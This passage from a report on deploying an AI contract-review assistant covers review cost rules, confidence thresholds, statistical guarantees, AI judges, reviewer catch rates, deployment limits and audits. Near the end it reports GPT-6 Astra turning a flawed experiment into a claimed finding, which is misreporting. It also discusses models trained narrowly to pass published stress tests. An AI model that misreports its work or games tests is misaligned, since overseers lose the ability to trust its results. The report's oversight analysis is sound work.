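If the error rate in the first band stays at 2%, about 500 tests would bring the upper limit below the break-even point of 3.75%. The second band would need about 2,500 tests if its rate stays at 3%, because that rate is much closer to break-even. If checking a test answer costs as much as a review, the 2,300 extra tests would cost $138,000. Skipping a review in this band saves $60 but lets through errors that cost $48 per contract on average, for a net gain of $12. The company would have to process 11,500 such contracts to recover the cost of the tests. If the true error rate were 6.4%, the company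 would lose an average of about $42 on each skipped review.

A cheaper plan is to keep reviewing the band and count the errors that reviewers find. The share of contracts in which they find an error equals the error rate multiplied by the catch rate. The rule uses only this share, so the company doesn't need to know how many errors reviewers miss. With these costs, review pays for itself wherever reviewers find an error in more than 3% of contracts (60 / 2,000).

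### Using the system's own confidence

The system's confidence in each answer might show which 7% of the 26–50 page contracts have wrong answers, even though length alone can't. This confidence could be a percentage the model states, the probability it assigns to its own words, or the result of asking it to check itself. Letting a system answer only when it is confident enough is called selective prediction. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to work by Chow in 1970 on when a classifier should refuse to decide.

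*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives the two standard measures. If a system answers *C* questions correctly and *E* wrongly out of *N*, and passes the rest on, then:

coverage = (*C* + *E*) / *N*

selective risk = *E* / (*C* + *E*)

In contract review, coverage is the share of answers that skip human review, and selective risk is the error rate among them. Plotting selective risk against coverage at every confidence threshold gives a risk–coverage curve. If confidence is informative, the error rate falls as a stricter threshold reduces coverage. The curve is flat if confidence is useless, and the company would do just as well choosing contracts for review at random.

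The same signal can work well on one task and poorly on another. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), a small Qwen model checked its own answers to multiple-choice questions. On school science questions, ranking answers by this check instead of by average word probability lowered the error rate among the top-ranked 80% from 36.9% to 27.1%. On questions about common misconceptions, the rate fell only from 44.4% to 39.5%, and another probability-based score did better than the check.

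*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested stated confidence on 16 newer systems. The researchers, most of them at the data and evaluation company Scale AI, used 750 questions about patient records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. For each system, they used half the cases to find the confidence threshold that met a reliability target with the least review, then checked it on the other half. The target was 76% correct verdicts after review, and a system qualified only if the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval was at least 76%.

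| System | Correct without review | Ranking quality (0.5 = chance) | Share sent to review | Qualified at 76% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 0.680 | 22.4% | yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 0.681 | 29.6% | yes |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 0.601 | 39.2% | yes |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 0.652 | 10.9% | no |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 0.563 | 100% | only with full review |

Ranking quality is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It had almost no relation to accuracy across the 16 systems. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 are equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needs a third more review because its stated confidence is less reliable at separating right answers from wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated confidence took only five different values, which left few thresholds to choose from, and only full review met the target.

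The best of the 16 systems had a ranking quality of only 0.711, so selecting answers by stated confidence still leaves many errors among those accepted. When Chatrath and colleagues accepted only the half of Claude Sonnet 5's answers in which it was most confident, 16% of the accepted answers were wrong.

### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

Picking the loosest confidence threshold that met the accuracy target in testing favours thresholds that met it by chance. Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, measured how often such thresholds later fail for models that choose from a list of options and return a probability for each. They missed the target in 147 of 190 evaluations where the test data and later data came from the same source, while thresholds set with a method called Learn then Test missed it in none.

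Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat each candidate threshold as a hypothesis to be tested. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) applies the method to selective prediction. For the contract assistant, it would go like this:

1. Collect answers to a random sample of contracts like those the assistant will receive. Record the confidence of each answer and whether it was right.
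2. Choose the highest acceptable error rate among unreviewed answers, say 5%, and the acceptable chance of exceeding it, also 5%.
3. List the candidate thresholds from strictest to loosest before looking at the results.
4. Starting with the strictest, count the answers that would skip review and the errors among them. Calculate an upper limit on the true error rate, which is the highest rate at which so few errors would still have a 5% chance of occurring.
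5. Stop at the first threshold whose upper limit is above 5%, and use the one before it. If the strictest threshold fails, review everything.

| Confidence needed to skip review (invented results, 1,000 contracts) | Answers that skip review | Errors among them | Measured error rate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 300 | 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| 95% | 600 | 12 | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| 90% | 750 | 26 | 3.5% | 4.8% |
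| 80% | 850 | 38 | 4.5% | 5.8% |

The company would choose 90%, which would send a quarter of the contracts to review. A tester who looked only at measured error rates would have chosen 80%. Testing several thresholds normally raises the chance that one passes by luck, but stopping at the first failure avoids this.

The guarantee depends on future contracts being drawn independently from the same mix as the test sample. Brom and Weigang show that this condition easily fails. When they collected new test items, the Learn then Test guarantee failed in two of six cases. A threshold set in English to guarantee 95% accuracy achieved it in only 8 of 51 other language versions, and ordinary typing errors also caused guarantees set on clean text to fail.

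*Conformal risk control* offers a different guarantee. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, limit an average loss, on the condition that a stricter setting never increases the loss on any case. The error rate among unreviewed answers doesn't fit this condition, because a stricter threshold can remove mostly right answers and so raise the rate. The share of *all* contracts that are both wrong and unreviewed does fit. With *k* such errors in *n* test contracts, the company may use the loosest threshold at which:

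(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ chosen limit

With a limit of 3% in the invented example, the 90% threshold passes at 27/1,001, or 2.7%, and the 80% threshold fails at 3.9%. This guarantee holds on average over many possible test samples, so a threshold chosen from one unlucky sample can still give a rate above the limit. Learn then Test controls the chance of that.

Neither guarantee replaces the cost rule. A limit on the average error rate can be met even when some groups of cases have much higher rates. In purchasing, contracts of up to 50 pages have an average error rate of 3.4%, so a guarantee that keeps the error rate among unreviewed contracts below 3.75% would allow the company to leave them all unreviewed. But contracts of 26–50 pages have an error rate of 7%, and leaving one unreviewed costs the company $52 more than reviewing it.

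### Combining length and confidence

A contract's length is known before the assistant runs, anyone can verify it, and it stays the same when the model changes. The assistant's confidence is available only after it answers, and the meaning of a given confidence level can change with the model or the prompt. But confidence can distinguish between contracts of the same length, so the two measures work best together, with a separate confidence threshold for each length band.

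Suppose that for the purchasing department's 26–50 page contracts, the error rate is 2% in the half with the most confident answers and 12% in the other half. For its 11–25 page contracts, the error rate is 7% in the fifth with the least confident answers and 2% in the rest. If the company stops reviewing the most confident half of the longer contracts and starts reviewing the least confident fifth of the shorter ones, reviews per thousand contracts fall from 300 to 260, remaining errors from about 23 to 21, and the total cost from $64,500 to $58,600.

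Separate thresholds also protect against changes in the mix of inputs. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) gave three small open models science questions and allowed errors in up to 10% of accepted answers. Their thresholds are based on upper limits like those in step 4, although they call the method conformal risk control. They set the thresholds using equal shares of easy, medium and hard questions, then raised the share of hard questions to half. With a single threshold, Qwen3-4B exceeded the 10% limit in 47% of trials, compared with 11% when the mix stayed the same. With a separate threshold for each difficulty group, it did not exceed the limit in any trial.

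That experiment exaggerates the problem somewhat, because Salem and colleagues defined difficulty by the model's own confidence. When they sorted the questions by another model's confidence instead, the failure rate was 31% with a single threshold and 2% with separate ones, so the single threshold is still clearly unsafe. A company that set one threshold on purchasing's contracts and then applied it in lending would change the mix of cases more than they did.

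A model answers fewer questions when every group must meet the limit. When Salem and colleagues required all groups to meet it at once, the share of questions that Qwen3-4B answered fell from 85% to 48%. Each group also needs enough tests of its own. To show an error rate below 3.75% by the calculation in step 4, a group needs at least 79 accepted answers with no errors. A company with few long contracts will usually do better to review them all than to look for a confidence threshold.

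A new prompt can invalidate a threshold too. When Salem and colleagues changed the prompt to ask for step-by-step reasoning and kept the old threshold, 20.3% of accepted answers were wrong, twice the limit. Setting a new threshold brought this down to 6.7%, but the share of questions answered fell from 67% to 36%.

### LeMAJ and partial review of legal answers

A second model can also select which answers a lawyer must review. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, built by the legal software company Robin AI with Amazon Web Services. A language model splits an answer about a contract into claims, marks each as correct, incorrect or irrelevant, and lists any important points the answer left out. An answer skips review if it has no incorrect claims and its relevance score, which also penalises omissions, is at least 0.80, or 0.85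 for the public LegalBench questions.

Enguehard and colleagues report time savings of up to 50% on the company's own data and up to 30% on LegalBench. The 50% is for non-disclosure agreements, the contract type with the largest saving of the nine. Across all nine types, LeMAJ cleared 270 of 870 answers, and estimated review time fell 31%, from 107 hours to about 74. For limited partnership agreements, the saving was only 13%.

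On LegalBench, LeMAJ cleared 51 of 150 answers. The researchers estimated the time needed to review the rest, rather than timing it, by multiplying the full review time by the share of answers that remained. This estimate assumes that the remaining answers take no longer to review than the cleared ones, but difficult answers probably do, so the actual saving may be smaller.

On a scale where 1 means completely correct, lawyers gave the cleared answers average correctness scores of 0.97 to 1 on the company's data and 0.96 on LegalBench. An average of 0.96 across 51 answers could mean two completely wrong answers or eight with minor faults. A company needs to know which, because a missed error does very different amounts of harm in the two cases. The scores are also weak evidence of how well LeMAJ selects answers, since more than 90% of all answers were fully correct before it selected any.

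A high average can also hide a judge's failure to catch errors. After extra training, a cheaper version of the judge, using a small Claude model, scored 82% on agreement with lawyers' markings, up from 45%. But it marked no claims as incorrect, while the lawyers had marked 24 out of 2,144. A judge like this would save time but clear wrong answers along with the right ones. The company should measure an automatic reviewer's catch rate on wrong answers separately from its overall agreement.

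Samani and Atkeson (2026), in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, make the same comparison with an older model, GPT-4, which checked plans for rearranging blocks. It rejected only 7 of 45 invalid plans (16%) and wrongly rejected 1 of 55 valid ones. By the cost rule, even a check this weak can be worth running if it costs a few cents, but it can't replace a reviewer who catches 80%. Samani and Atkeson also advise checking a random sample of the outputs that normally skip review, because otherwise nobody will notice if those outputs get worse.

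### How many errors reviewers catch

The 80% catch rate is invented, and real figures are scarce. Chatrath and colleagues didn't measure their reviewers either, but assumed that 90% of reviewed cases end with the right verdict. Under that assumption, no amount of review can raise reliability above 90%. They also calculated how accurate reviewers would have to be for each system to qualify. For GPT-5.5, 66% was enough, but GPT-5.6 Luna needed 89%, so a review team slightly less accurate than assumed would disqualify it.

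People seem to miss many errors, as the human checkers did in the 2024 *Nature* study of older models. Enguehard and colleagues had two legal experts grade the correctness of 150 answers on a five-point scale, and the two gave the same grade only 77% of the time. Some of the disagreements may have been between "completely" and "mostly" correct. Agreement rose to 88% when the experts instead marked each claim separately, which suggests that a company could improve its reviews by splitting answers into claims. Agreement on relevance, which includes omissions, was low with both methods (53% and 54%). Agreement is an imperfect guide to accuracy, because two experts can miss the same error.

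Review may be less reliable in routine work than in these experiments because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer without checking it properly. Enguehard and colleagues' experts knew they were grading answers. A lawyer who reviews the assistant's work on 26–50 page contracts will find nothing wrong in at least 93 of every 100, and may start to skim. Seeing a high confidence score could make this worse, so the company can hide the score and, for some contracts, have the lawyer answer the question before seeing the assistant's answer.

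Reviewers may also do worse on long documents, for the same reason the assistant does. Four lawyers described their checking methods to Enguehard and colleagues. One compares each sentence of the answer with the corresponding part of the contract, which takes about the same effort however long the contract is, if the answer cites the right clause. Another also searches the whole contract for keywords to see whether the answer left anything out, then scrolls through it once more. Checking for omissions gets harder as the contract grows, and a keyword search won't find an exception that uses different words. The interviews explain how length could lower the catch rate, but don't measure by how much.

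Review times also vary by document type. In the LeMAJ data, reviewing an answer took an average of 4.5 minutes for a lease and about 11 for a shareholders' agreement, so a flat $60 per review is too simple for a company that handles both.

A lower catch rate changes the remaining errors much more than it changes which contracts need review. If the invented company's reviewers catch 50% of errors, the break-even error rate rises to 6%, and review is still worth its cost for every band over 25 pages. But lending's remaining error rate rises from 3.2% to 7.4%. If reviewers catch 80% of errors in contracts of up to 50 pages, 65% in those of 51–100 pages and 50% in longer ones, the rate is 6.2%. A manager who sees that 85% of contracts get a human check might wrongly assume that the errors are under control.

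The company can measure the catch rate by planting known errors in the review queue. The testers replace some right answers with wrong ones in each length band, don't tell the reviewers which, and correct any that get through before anyone relies on them. If reviewers catch 80 of 100 planted errors in a band, the 95% interval for the catch rate is 71–87%. The testers should spread the planted errors over several months, because reviewers who suddenly find many errors will look harder than usual. They should include omissions as well as wrong numbers, since a missing exception is harder to spot than a wrong notice period.

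## Setting the limits of deployment and checking them in use

Even careful reviewers miss some errors, and on the longest contracts they may miss more than the company can accept. The company then needs a deployment limit, beyond which nobody uses the assistant. Automated-vehicle engineers use the term "operational design domain" (ODD) for the stated conditions under which a system should work.

### From roads to documents

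The term "operational design domain" (ODD) comes from J3016, a standard in which the engineering association SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels. A vehicle's ODD can specify types of road, speeds, weather and times of day. For example, one might cover only motorways in daylight and without snow. At level 3, the system alerts the driver to take over when it is about to leave its ODD. At level 4, it has to bring the vehicle to a safe stop by itself if nobody takes over. Only a level 5 system, which would drive wherever a person can, has no such limits.

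*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), a paper from the security firm Trail of Bits, proposed operational design domains (ODDs) for AI systems in general. Khlaaf objected that most auditors examine a model's general properties without considering where it will be used. A general-purpose model has so many possible uses that nobody can assess all the risks. The risks are much easier to assess for an assistant that receives only English supply and loan contracts.

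Khlaaf also separates what a system has to do from the harm it must avoid while doing it. In one driving example, the vehicle has to move into the correct lane for a turn, but it must not cross a lane boundary if this would make other road users brake, accelerate or corner harder than a stated amount. For the contract assistant, the task might be to find the liability cap, and the safety requirement might be never to state a cap that the contract doesn't support. Accuracy measures how well the assistant does the task, while the fabrication rate measures how often it breaks the safety requirement. A limit based on accuracy alone could therefore admit contracts on which the assistant invents answers.

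The Alan Turing Institute's *Safety Envelope Testing* describes how to find the edges of an ODD. Testers define the intended conditions, build cases that approach and exceed them, measure how performance declines, and then set the limits with a safety margin. If the contract assistant is limited to 100 pages, its testers should still run contracts of 120 and 150 pages. Someone will eventually upload a scan with a wrong page count, and the company needs to know whether the assistant will make slightly more errors or fail completely. The institute warns that testers can't cover every boundary condition and that results may not carry over to untested situations.

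### What makes a limit usable

A limit is usable if the company declares it in advance and someone can check it on the input before the system runs. "Contracts of up to 100 pages" meets both conditions. "Straightforward contracts" is too vague, because two lawyers would apply it differently. "Contracts on which the assistant is confident" fails the second condition, because the confidence is known only after the assistant has answered. Declaring the limit in advance matters because a company that sets it after seeing the errors can always set it to exclude them.

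In a related argument, *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) ranks verifiers, the tools that check a model's output, on six levels by analogy with driving automation. Upper-level verifiers guarantee a complete check only within an ODD and return an explicit "can't decide" for anything outside it. Lower-level verifiers don't indicate what they left unchecked.

According to Yin, a check can be complete only for properties that can be specified formally, which excludes legal analysis as a whole. A program can list every capitalised term in a contract and check that each has a definition, but it can't establish that the contract contains every clause it should, such as the waiver missing from Perini's contract with the casino. The company can therefore make "no undefined capitalised terms" part of its limit, but not "no missing provisions". Yin offers the levels as a conceptual proposal, and the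 supporting survey relied on abstracts for 11 of its 17 papers, but the distinction between the two kinds of check holds regardless.

### Three zones for the contract assistant

Suppose the invented company decides that at most 4% of answers in any length band may be wrong when they reach the user. If reviewers catch 80% of errors, the other 20% reach the user.

| Contract length (invented figures) | Error rate | Errors left | Zone | Purchasing's share | Lending's share |
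|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 25 pages | 2–3% | 2–3% | Unreviewed | 70% | 15% |
| 26–50 pages | 7% | 1.4% | Reviewed | 20% | 25% |
| 51–100 pages | 15% | 3.0% | Reviewed | 8% | 30% |
| 101–200 pages | 26% | 5.2% | Not used | 2% | 30% |

The cost rule for review sets the 25-page boundary, and the 4% ceiling sets the 100-page boundary. The 25-page boundary is still provisional because the company has too few tests to justify ending its review of contracts of 11–25 pages.

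With only 200 tests per band, the error rates on either side of the second boundary are uncertain. The rate for 101–200 pages could be as low as 20.4%, but that would still leave 4.1% after review, so the band fails even on a favourable reading of the results. The rate for 51–100 pages could be as high as 20.6%, which would also leave 4.1%, so that band passes on the measured rate, but only by a small margin. It would also exceed the 4% limit if reviewers caught less than 73% of the errors in these contracts.

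The fitted curve allows a finer limit than the bands do. A 4% ceiling on errors after review corresponds to a 20% error rate before review, which the curve reaches at about 110 pages, with an interval from 85 to 140. A company that wants a margin for sampling error would set the limit at 85 pages. The invented company keeps its limit at 100 pages because lawyers will remember that number, and it plans to run more tests between 75 and 125 pages.

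### When two permitted difficulties meet

Setting a separate limit for each factor can let through a contract that is difficult in two ways at once. Suppose the assistant fabricates an answer in 12% of cases where a contract of at most 10 pages is missing one needed definition. Reviewers catch most of these fabrications, leaving them in 2.4% of cases, so the company permits one missing definition if a lawyer reviews the answer. It also permits reviewed contracts of up to 100 pages. A 100-page contract with one missing definition is within both limits, even though the 2.4% rate is only for contracts of at most 10 pages.

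But if the assistant fabricates answers for 40% of those contracts (another invented figure), 8% of the answers will still be wrong after review. Reviewers may also catch fewer of these errors, because checking that a definition is absent means searching the whole contract. If they catch only half, 20% of the answers will still be wrong.

The average error rate for the length band would barely show this. If 5% of the contracts of 51–100 pages lack a needed definition, the band's error rate before review rises from 15% to about 16%. The rate after review is then 3.3%, which still meets the ceiling.

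Separate limits can fail even when the two difficulties don't make each other worse. Suppose the assistant's error rate is 10% when lawyers type only keywords about short contracts, which leaves 2.0% after review. Full questions about contracts of 51–100 pages leave 3.0%. Luo and colleagues' formula for factors that act independently would give keyword queries about these longer contracts a success rate of 0.85 × 0.90 / 0.98, or 78%. The 22% error rate would leave 4.4% after review, above the ceiling. Where factors interact, as they did in *MedDialBench* whenever patients invented facts, the result would be worse.

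The company therefore needs limits on combinations, starting with the pairs it has tested. A program checks each incoming contract for undefined capitalised terms. If it finds one, a short contract moves from the unreviewed zone to the reviewed zone, and a contract of more than 25 pages goes straight to a lawyer. The program will flag some terms that don't affect the question, so the company will send some contracts to lawyers unnecessarily. It will also miss uncapitalised terms whose missing definitions do affect the question, so the company still relies on the assistant to flag those.

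### Refusing, splitting or handing over

The simplest response to a contract beyond the limit is to refuse it. This takes almost no software work, but the lawyer still needs an answer and may paste the contract into another tool. A refusal should at least include the reason and where to send the contract.

Splitting the document could reduce errors because the assistant does better on shorter texts. Consider a 150-page contract split into three 50-page parts, only one of which contains the answer. Suppose the assistant reads that part correctly 93% of the time and wrongly finds an answer in each of the others 5% of the time. If these errors are independent, it handles all three parts correctly in 84% of cases (0.93 × 0.95 × 0.95). The error rate is then 16%, compared with 26% for the whole contract, and review would reduce it to 3.2%.

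Now suppose one question in ten depends on a definition that splitting has put in another part of the contract, and the assistant gets all of those wrong. The error rate rises to 24.5%, and 4.9% of answers are still wrong after review. Attaching the definitions section to every part would help, but wouldn't cover definitions scattered through the annexes. Software that splits contracts and merges the answers is in effect a new system, and the company has to test it as a whole before raising the limit.

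The third option is to give the contract to a lawyer who works without the assistant. Suppose this costs $240 and the lawyer makes errors in 2% of cases. If each error costs $2,000, the average cost is $280 per contract. Using the assistant with review costs $60 plus 5.2% of $2,000, or $164, which is $116 less. On average cost alone, the company should use the assistant even on the longest contracts. The company's 4% ceiling adds $116 to the cost of 300 in every thousand lending contracts, or $34,800, and adds about $2,300 per thousand purchasing contracts.

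The ceiling may still be justified, because the $2,000 is an average and a company may want protection against rare errors that cost millions. But whoever sets the ceiling should know how much it costs and should measure the lawyers' error rate on the same test contracts. If lawyers working alone also get 5% of long contracts wrong, the ceiling has very little benefit.

A better model could raise the limit, but a higher score on easy inputs doesn't guarantee that it will. Luo and colleagues tested five models and found a gap of 21.2 points between the best and worst when patients were cooperative. When patients invented facts, the gap shrank to 14.1 points, and GPT-5.4 replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the best model.

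### Reliability over the next fifty contracts

Within these limits, about 22 of every 980 answers in purchasing would still be wrong, or 2.3%. A manager may find it more useful to know the chance of a month with no wrong answers. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for estimating this kind of probability, called HIP-LLM. It uses the software engineering definition of reliability, which is the probability of completing a given number of future tasks without a failure under a given operational profile (what this reference calls a traffic mix).

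If errors are independent and the 2.3% error rate is exact, the chance that the next 50 answers in purchasing are all correct is 0.977⁵⁰, or about 31%. For the next ten, it is 79%. An assistant that is right nearly 98% of the time will therefore probably make at least one uncaught error in 50 contracts.

HIP-LLM estimates a range for the error rate rather than a single value. It arranges tasks in a hierarchy and weights each level by its share of use. It uses results from one task to help estimate the error rate on related tasks, such as programming in Python and in C++, but not across distant fields such as law and programming. It then combines the test results with what the assessors believed before testing. Assessors often disagree about this, so HIP-LLM calculates the result for a set of starting beliefs and reports the range.

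A simplified calculation shows the effect. The company wants to use the assistant on a new type of contract and has run 20 tests, with one error. One lawyer expects an error rate of 2%, as for short supply agreements, and another expects 20%. If the company gives each opinion the same weight as 20 tests, the estimates are:

- (20 × 0.02 + 1) / 40 = 3.5%
- (20 × 0.20 + 1) / 40 = 12.5%

The range is too wide to decide whether the contracts need review. With 200 tests and ten errors, the same two opinions lead to estimates of 4.7% and 6.4%. Both are above the break-even rate of 3.75%, so the lawyers can agree on review without settling their original disagreement. The full method produces ranges for whole probability distributions, including the chance of a run without failures.

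Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues assume that tasks arrive independently from the stated profile and that each runs in a fresh session. This assumption fails for agents that carry memory from one task to the next. It would also fail if a lawyer asked ten questions in one chat, because an early misreading could affect the later answers.

Khlaaf's paper raises a deeper objection to this kind of calculation. Methods from hardware safety rely on measured rates of random failure, such as how often a component breaks. Software failures are systematic, meaning they follow from the design, and Khlaaf argues that treating them as random doesn't reveal the underlying design faults. Reliability engineers can reply that the inputs arrive at random even if the failures aren't random. An assistant that always misreads annexes will fail as often as contracts with annexes arrive. HIP-LLM can estimate that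 frequency, but someone still has to read the failed answers to discover that annexes are the cause.

### What the EU will require sellers to declare

The European Union's AI Act makes some of this a legal duty for high-risk systems. These include AI used in hiring, assessing people's creditworthiness, and helping judges interpret the law. An assistant for a company's own commercial contracts would probably not count as high-risk, but its buyers could still ask for the same information.

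Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their life, but neither it nor Article 13 sets a minimum score. Providers must state the accuracy levels, and the metrics used to measure them, in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe the system's intended purpose, the accuracy and robustness that users can expect, any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect them, and the measures for human oversight.

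A provider might try to meet the duty to declare accuracy with a single average, but the duty to describe circumstances that affect accuracy is harder to meet that way. A provider that knows its product's error rate rises from 2% to 26% as documents get longer would struggle to justify leaving this out of the instructions. A performance curve and a declared limit supply most of what Article 13 requires on this point.

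None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

### Do test results predict real use?

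Microsoft's PeopleLens is a pair of smart glasses that tells blind children who is near them. Microsoft's *Assessing AI system performance* reports that its face recognition model had earlier been more than 90% accurate. When the developers combined this model with another that locates people, the whole system recognised only 10% of people in a realistic set of images, where people did not always face the camera. A curve of performance against head angle might well have predicted much of the drop, provided the testers ran the complete system.

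Other gaps arise when people use the model. HELPMed, a preregistered randomised study published as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave people descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong. Given the descriptions directly, the models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. Members of the public who consulted the same models identified them in no more than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group without the models. The paper also cites a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI assistance than without it.

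The models in HELPMed are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions. But the size of the gap shows how much can go wrong when people use a capable model. They may leave out a symptom or fail to recognise the right suggestion among several. A test that gives the model a complete description and marks its answer does not measure either problem.

Luo and colleagues' tests with simulated patients suggest that better questioning would solve part of the problem, though more questions did not make up for invented facts. When patients both held information back and tried to dominate the conversation, models that had asked 17 or 18 rounds of questions at baseline lost 12 to 14 points of the relevant information, while those that had asked 9 to 11 rounds lost 16 to 18.

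Epoch AI tested six current models on its own staff's work, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's combined index of many AI capability benchmarks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, published 17 November 2026) reports that none of the six met the standard Epoch sets for employees.

Earlier models fell short of that standard in an October trial. Six models each attempted 11 tasks once, without human help, in five areas including graphic design, data tools and research planning. They were given about as much background as a new employee (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the marking criteria on average, and counts this as failure because every piece of work would have had to be rejected or revised.

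In one failure, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models with a token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported this as a finding about the models' abilities. Anyone who has drawn a performance curve will recognize this mistake. The trial's scores also don't include one success. Epoch removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and staff now partly automate that step.

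The trial had only 11 tasks and one attempt at each, so it can't give precise success rates, and other employers' work may be easier or harder to automate. Its tasks also required judgement about what to do, while a contract question usually has a definite answer. The trial is therefore weak evidence about contract review, but it is good evidence that employers can't tell from a lead on benchmarks which jobs they can hand over to AI.

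None of these studies drew a performance curve and checked it against errors in use. They give a company reason to trust a curve only for the inputs and complete set-up used in testing, and to check other inputs and set-ups itself.

### Checks before and after launch

The first check is a trial in which the assistant answers questions about live contracts while lawyers do the same work as before without seeing its answers, so its errors have no consequences. A second lawyer settles any disagreement between them and the assistant. In the invented example, the purchasing department runs the trial on 490 contracts of up to 100 pages. The predicted number of errors, based on the curve and the traffic mix, is about 21. Allowing for chance in both the original tests and the trial, about 10 to 33 errors would be consistent with that prediction. If there are 40, the real contracts are harder than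 the test contracts in some way, and the testers should look for the missing factor before launch.

This trial can't detect the kind of failure found in HELPMed, because nobody acts on the assistant's answers. The company should therefore follow it with a short exercise in which lawyers use the assistant on closed contracts and testers mark the lawyers' conclusions.

After launch, the company audits a random sample of unreviewed answers from each length band, so that contracts of the most common lengths don't fill the sample. The audits must also cover the shortest contracts, since Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues found no range of easy items on which older models were free of mistakes. If a lawyer checks 50 answers a month from contracts of up to 10 pages, an error rate of 2% would produce about six errors in the 300 answers checked over six months. At that rate, twelve or more errors would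 occur by chance only about 2% of the time, so if the audit finds that many, the company should bring back full review for that band while it investigates.

Auditors should record which errors users notice and correct. PeopleLens users could often fix a missed identification by looking up, because the glasses signalled when they were pointing at someone's chest. Users had no similar way to fix the error when the glasses identified someone who had already left, so Microsoft focused its assessment on those errors. A lawyer using a contract assistant will probably notice an answer that cites a clause from the wrong agreement, but may miss a plausible notice period taken from the wrong clause.

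Changes in the mix of incoming contracts are easier to detect, because software can count the pages of every contract as it arrives. In a normal week, about 10 of the purchasing department's 100 contracts have more than 50 pages. By chance alone, the number would reach 18 about once in a hundred weeks, so 18 is a reasonable level for an alarm. The company can set similar alarms for poor scans, undefined terms and new types of contract.

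Error rates by band help explain a rise in the average. If the average rises while the rate in each band stays the same, the mix has shifted towards harder contracts. The assistant may be working as before, and the company needs more reviewers. If the rates within the bands rise, either the assistant has changed or the contracts have become harder in a way that length doesn't capture.

Finally, the company repeats its stress tests after every change to the model, the prompt template or the software that prepares the documents. An upgrade can make performance worse, as when long-document scores fell from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7. A quick version of the tests would use the 200 seed questions at three points: short contracts, 100-page contracts, and 100-page contracts with a needed definition missing. Because these 600 tests reuse the same questions, the testers can compare old and new results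 question by question. If the changed system does worse at any of the three points, they run the full plan before anyone uses it. They also have to reset any confidence thresholds.

For this to work, the company has to know when the model changes. It should ask its supplier for a fixed, dated version and for notice before that version is withdrawn.

### When the stress test becomes a target

Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. This has happened to benchmarks. Hong, Burnham and Bye note that developers sometimes train models to do well on a particular benchmark. The same could happen with a published stress test. If suppliers know that buyers test systems on contracts of 50, 100 and 200 pages, padded with essays, they can train their systems on such contracts.

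Training for a stress test isn't always cheating, because a model that learns to find clauses in padded contracts may also get better at finding them in real ones. The training is harmful when the model improves only on the test's own questions, padding or types of defect. OpenAI's training on missing images was followed by much smaller gains on other unanswerable questions, which suggests how narrow an improvement can be.

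The buyer can tell the two apart by publishing the method and keeping the items secret. It builds a second set of tests from new contracts, with a different kind of padding and different missing definitions. If a supplier's model scores 95% on the published items and 80% on equally difficult new ones, some of its apparent skill is specific to the published test. Each secret set becomes less reliable with use, particularly when tests run on the supplier's own servers, where the supplier may be able to keep the contracts. The buyer therefore needs a steady supply of new seed contracts, which it can take from its monthly audits.

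If the test items are kept secret, outsiders can't check the results. An independent tester could hold the items and run them for several buyers, but the buyers would get a performance curve for a shared set of contracts instead of for their own contracts.

The company's own staff can also focus on passing the test or meeting the page limit, at the expense of reliable answers. If the testers keep adjusting the prompt template until it passes on all 200 questions, they have no separate set left to confirm its score. Lawyers may discover that the assistant accepts up to 100 pages and start removing annexes to get under the limit. The contracts would then pass the length check but could lack definitions that the answers need. A sudden increase in contracts of 95 to 100 pages would be a sign of this, and the company could detect it from the page counts it already collects.
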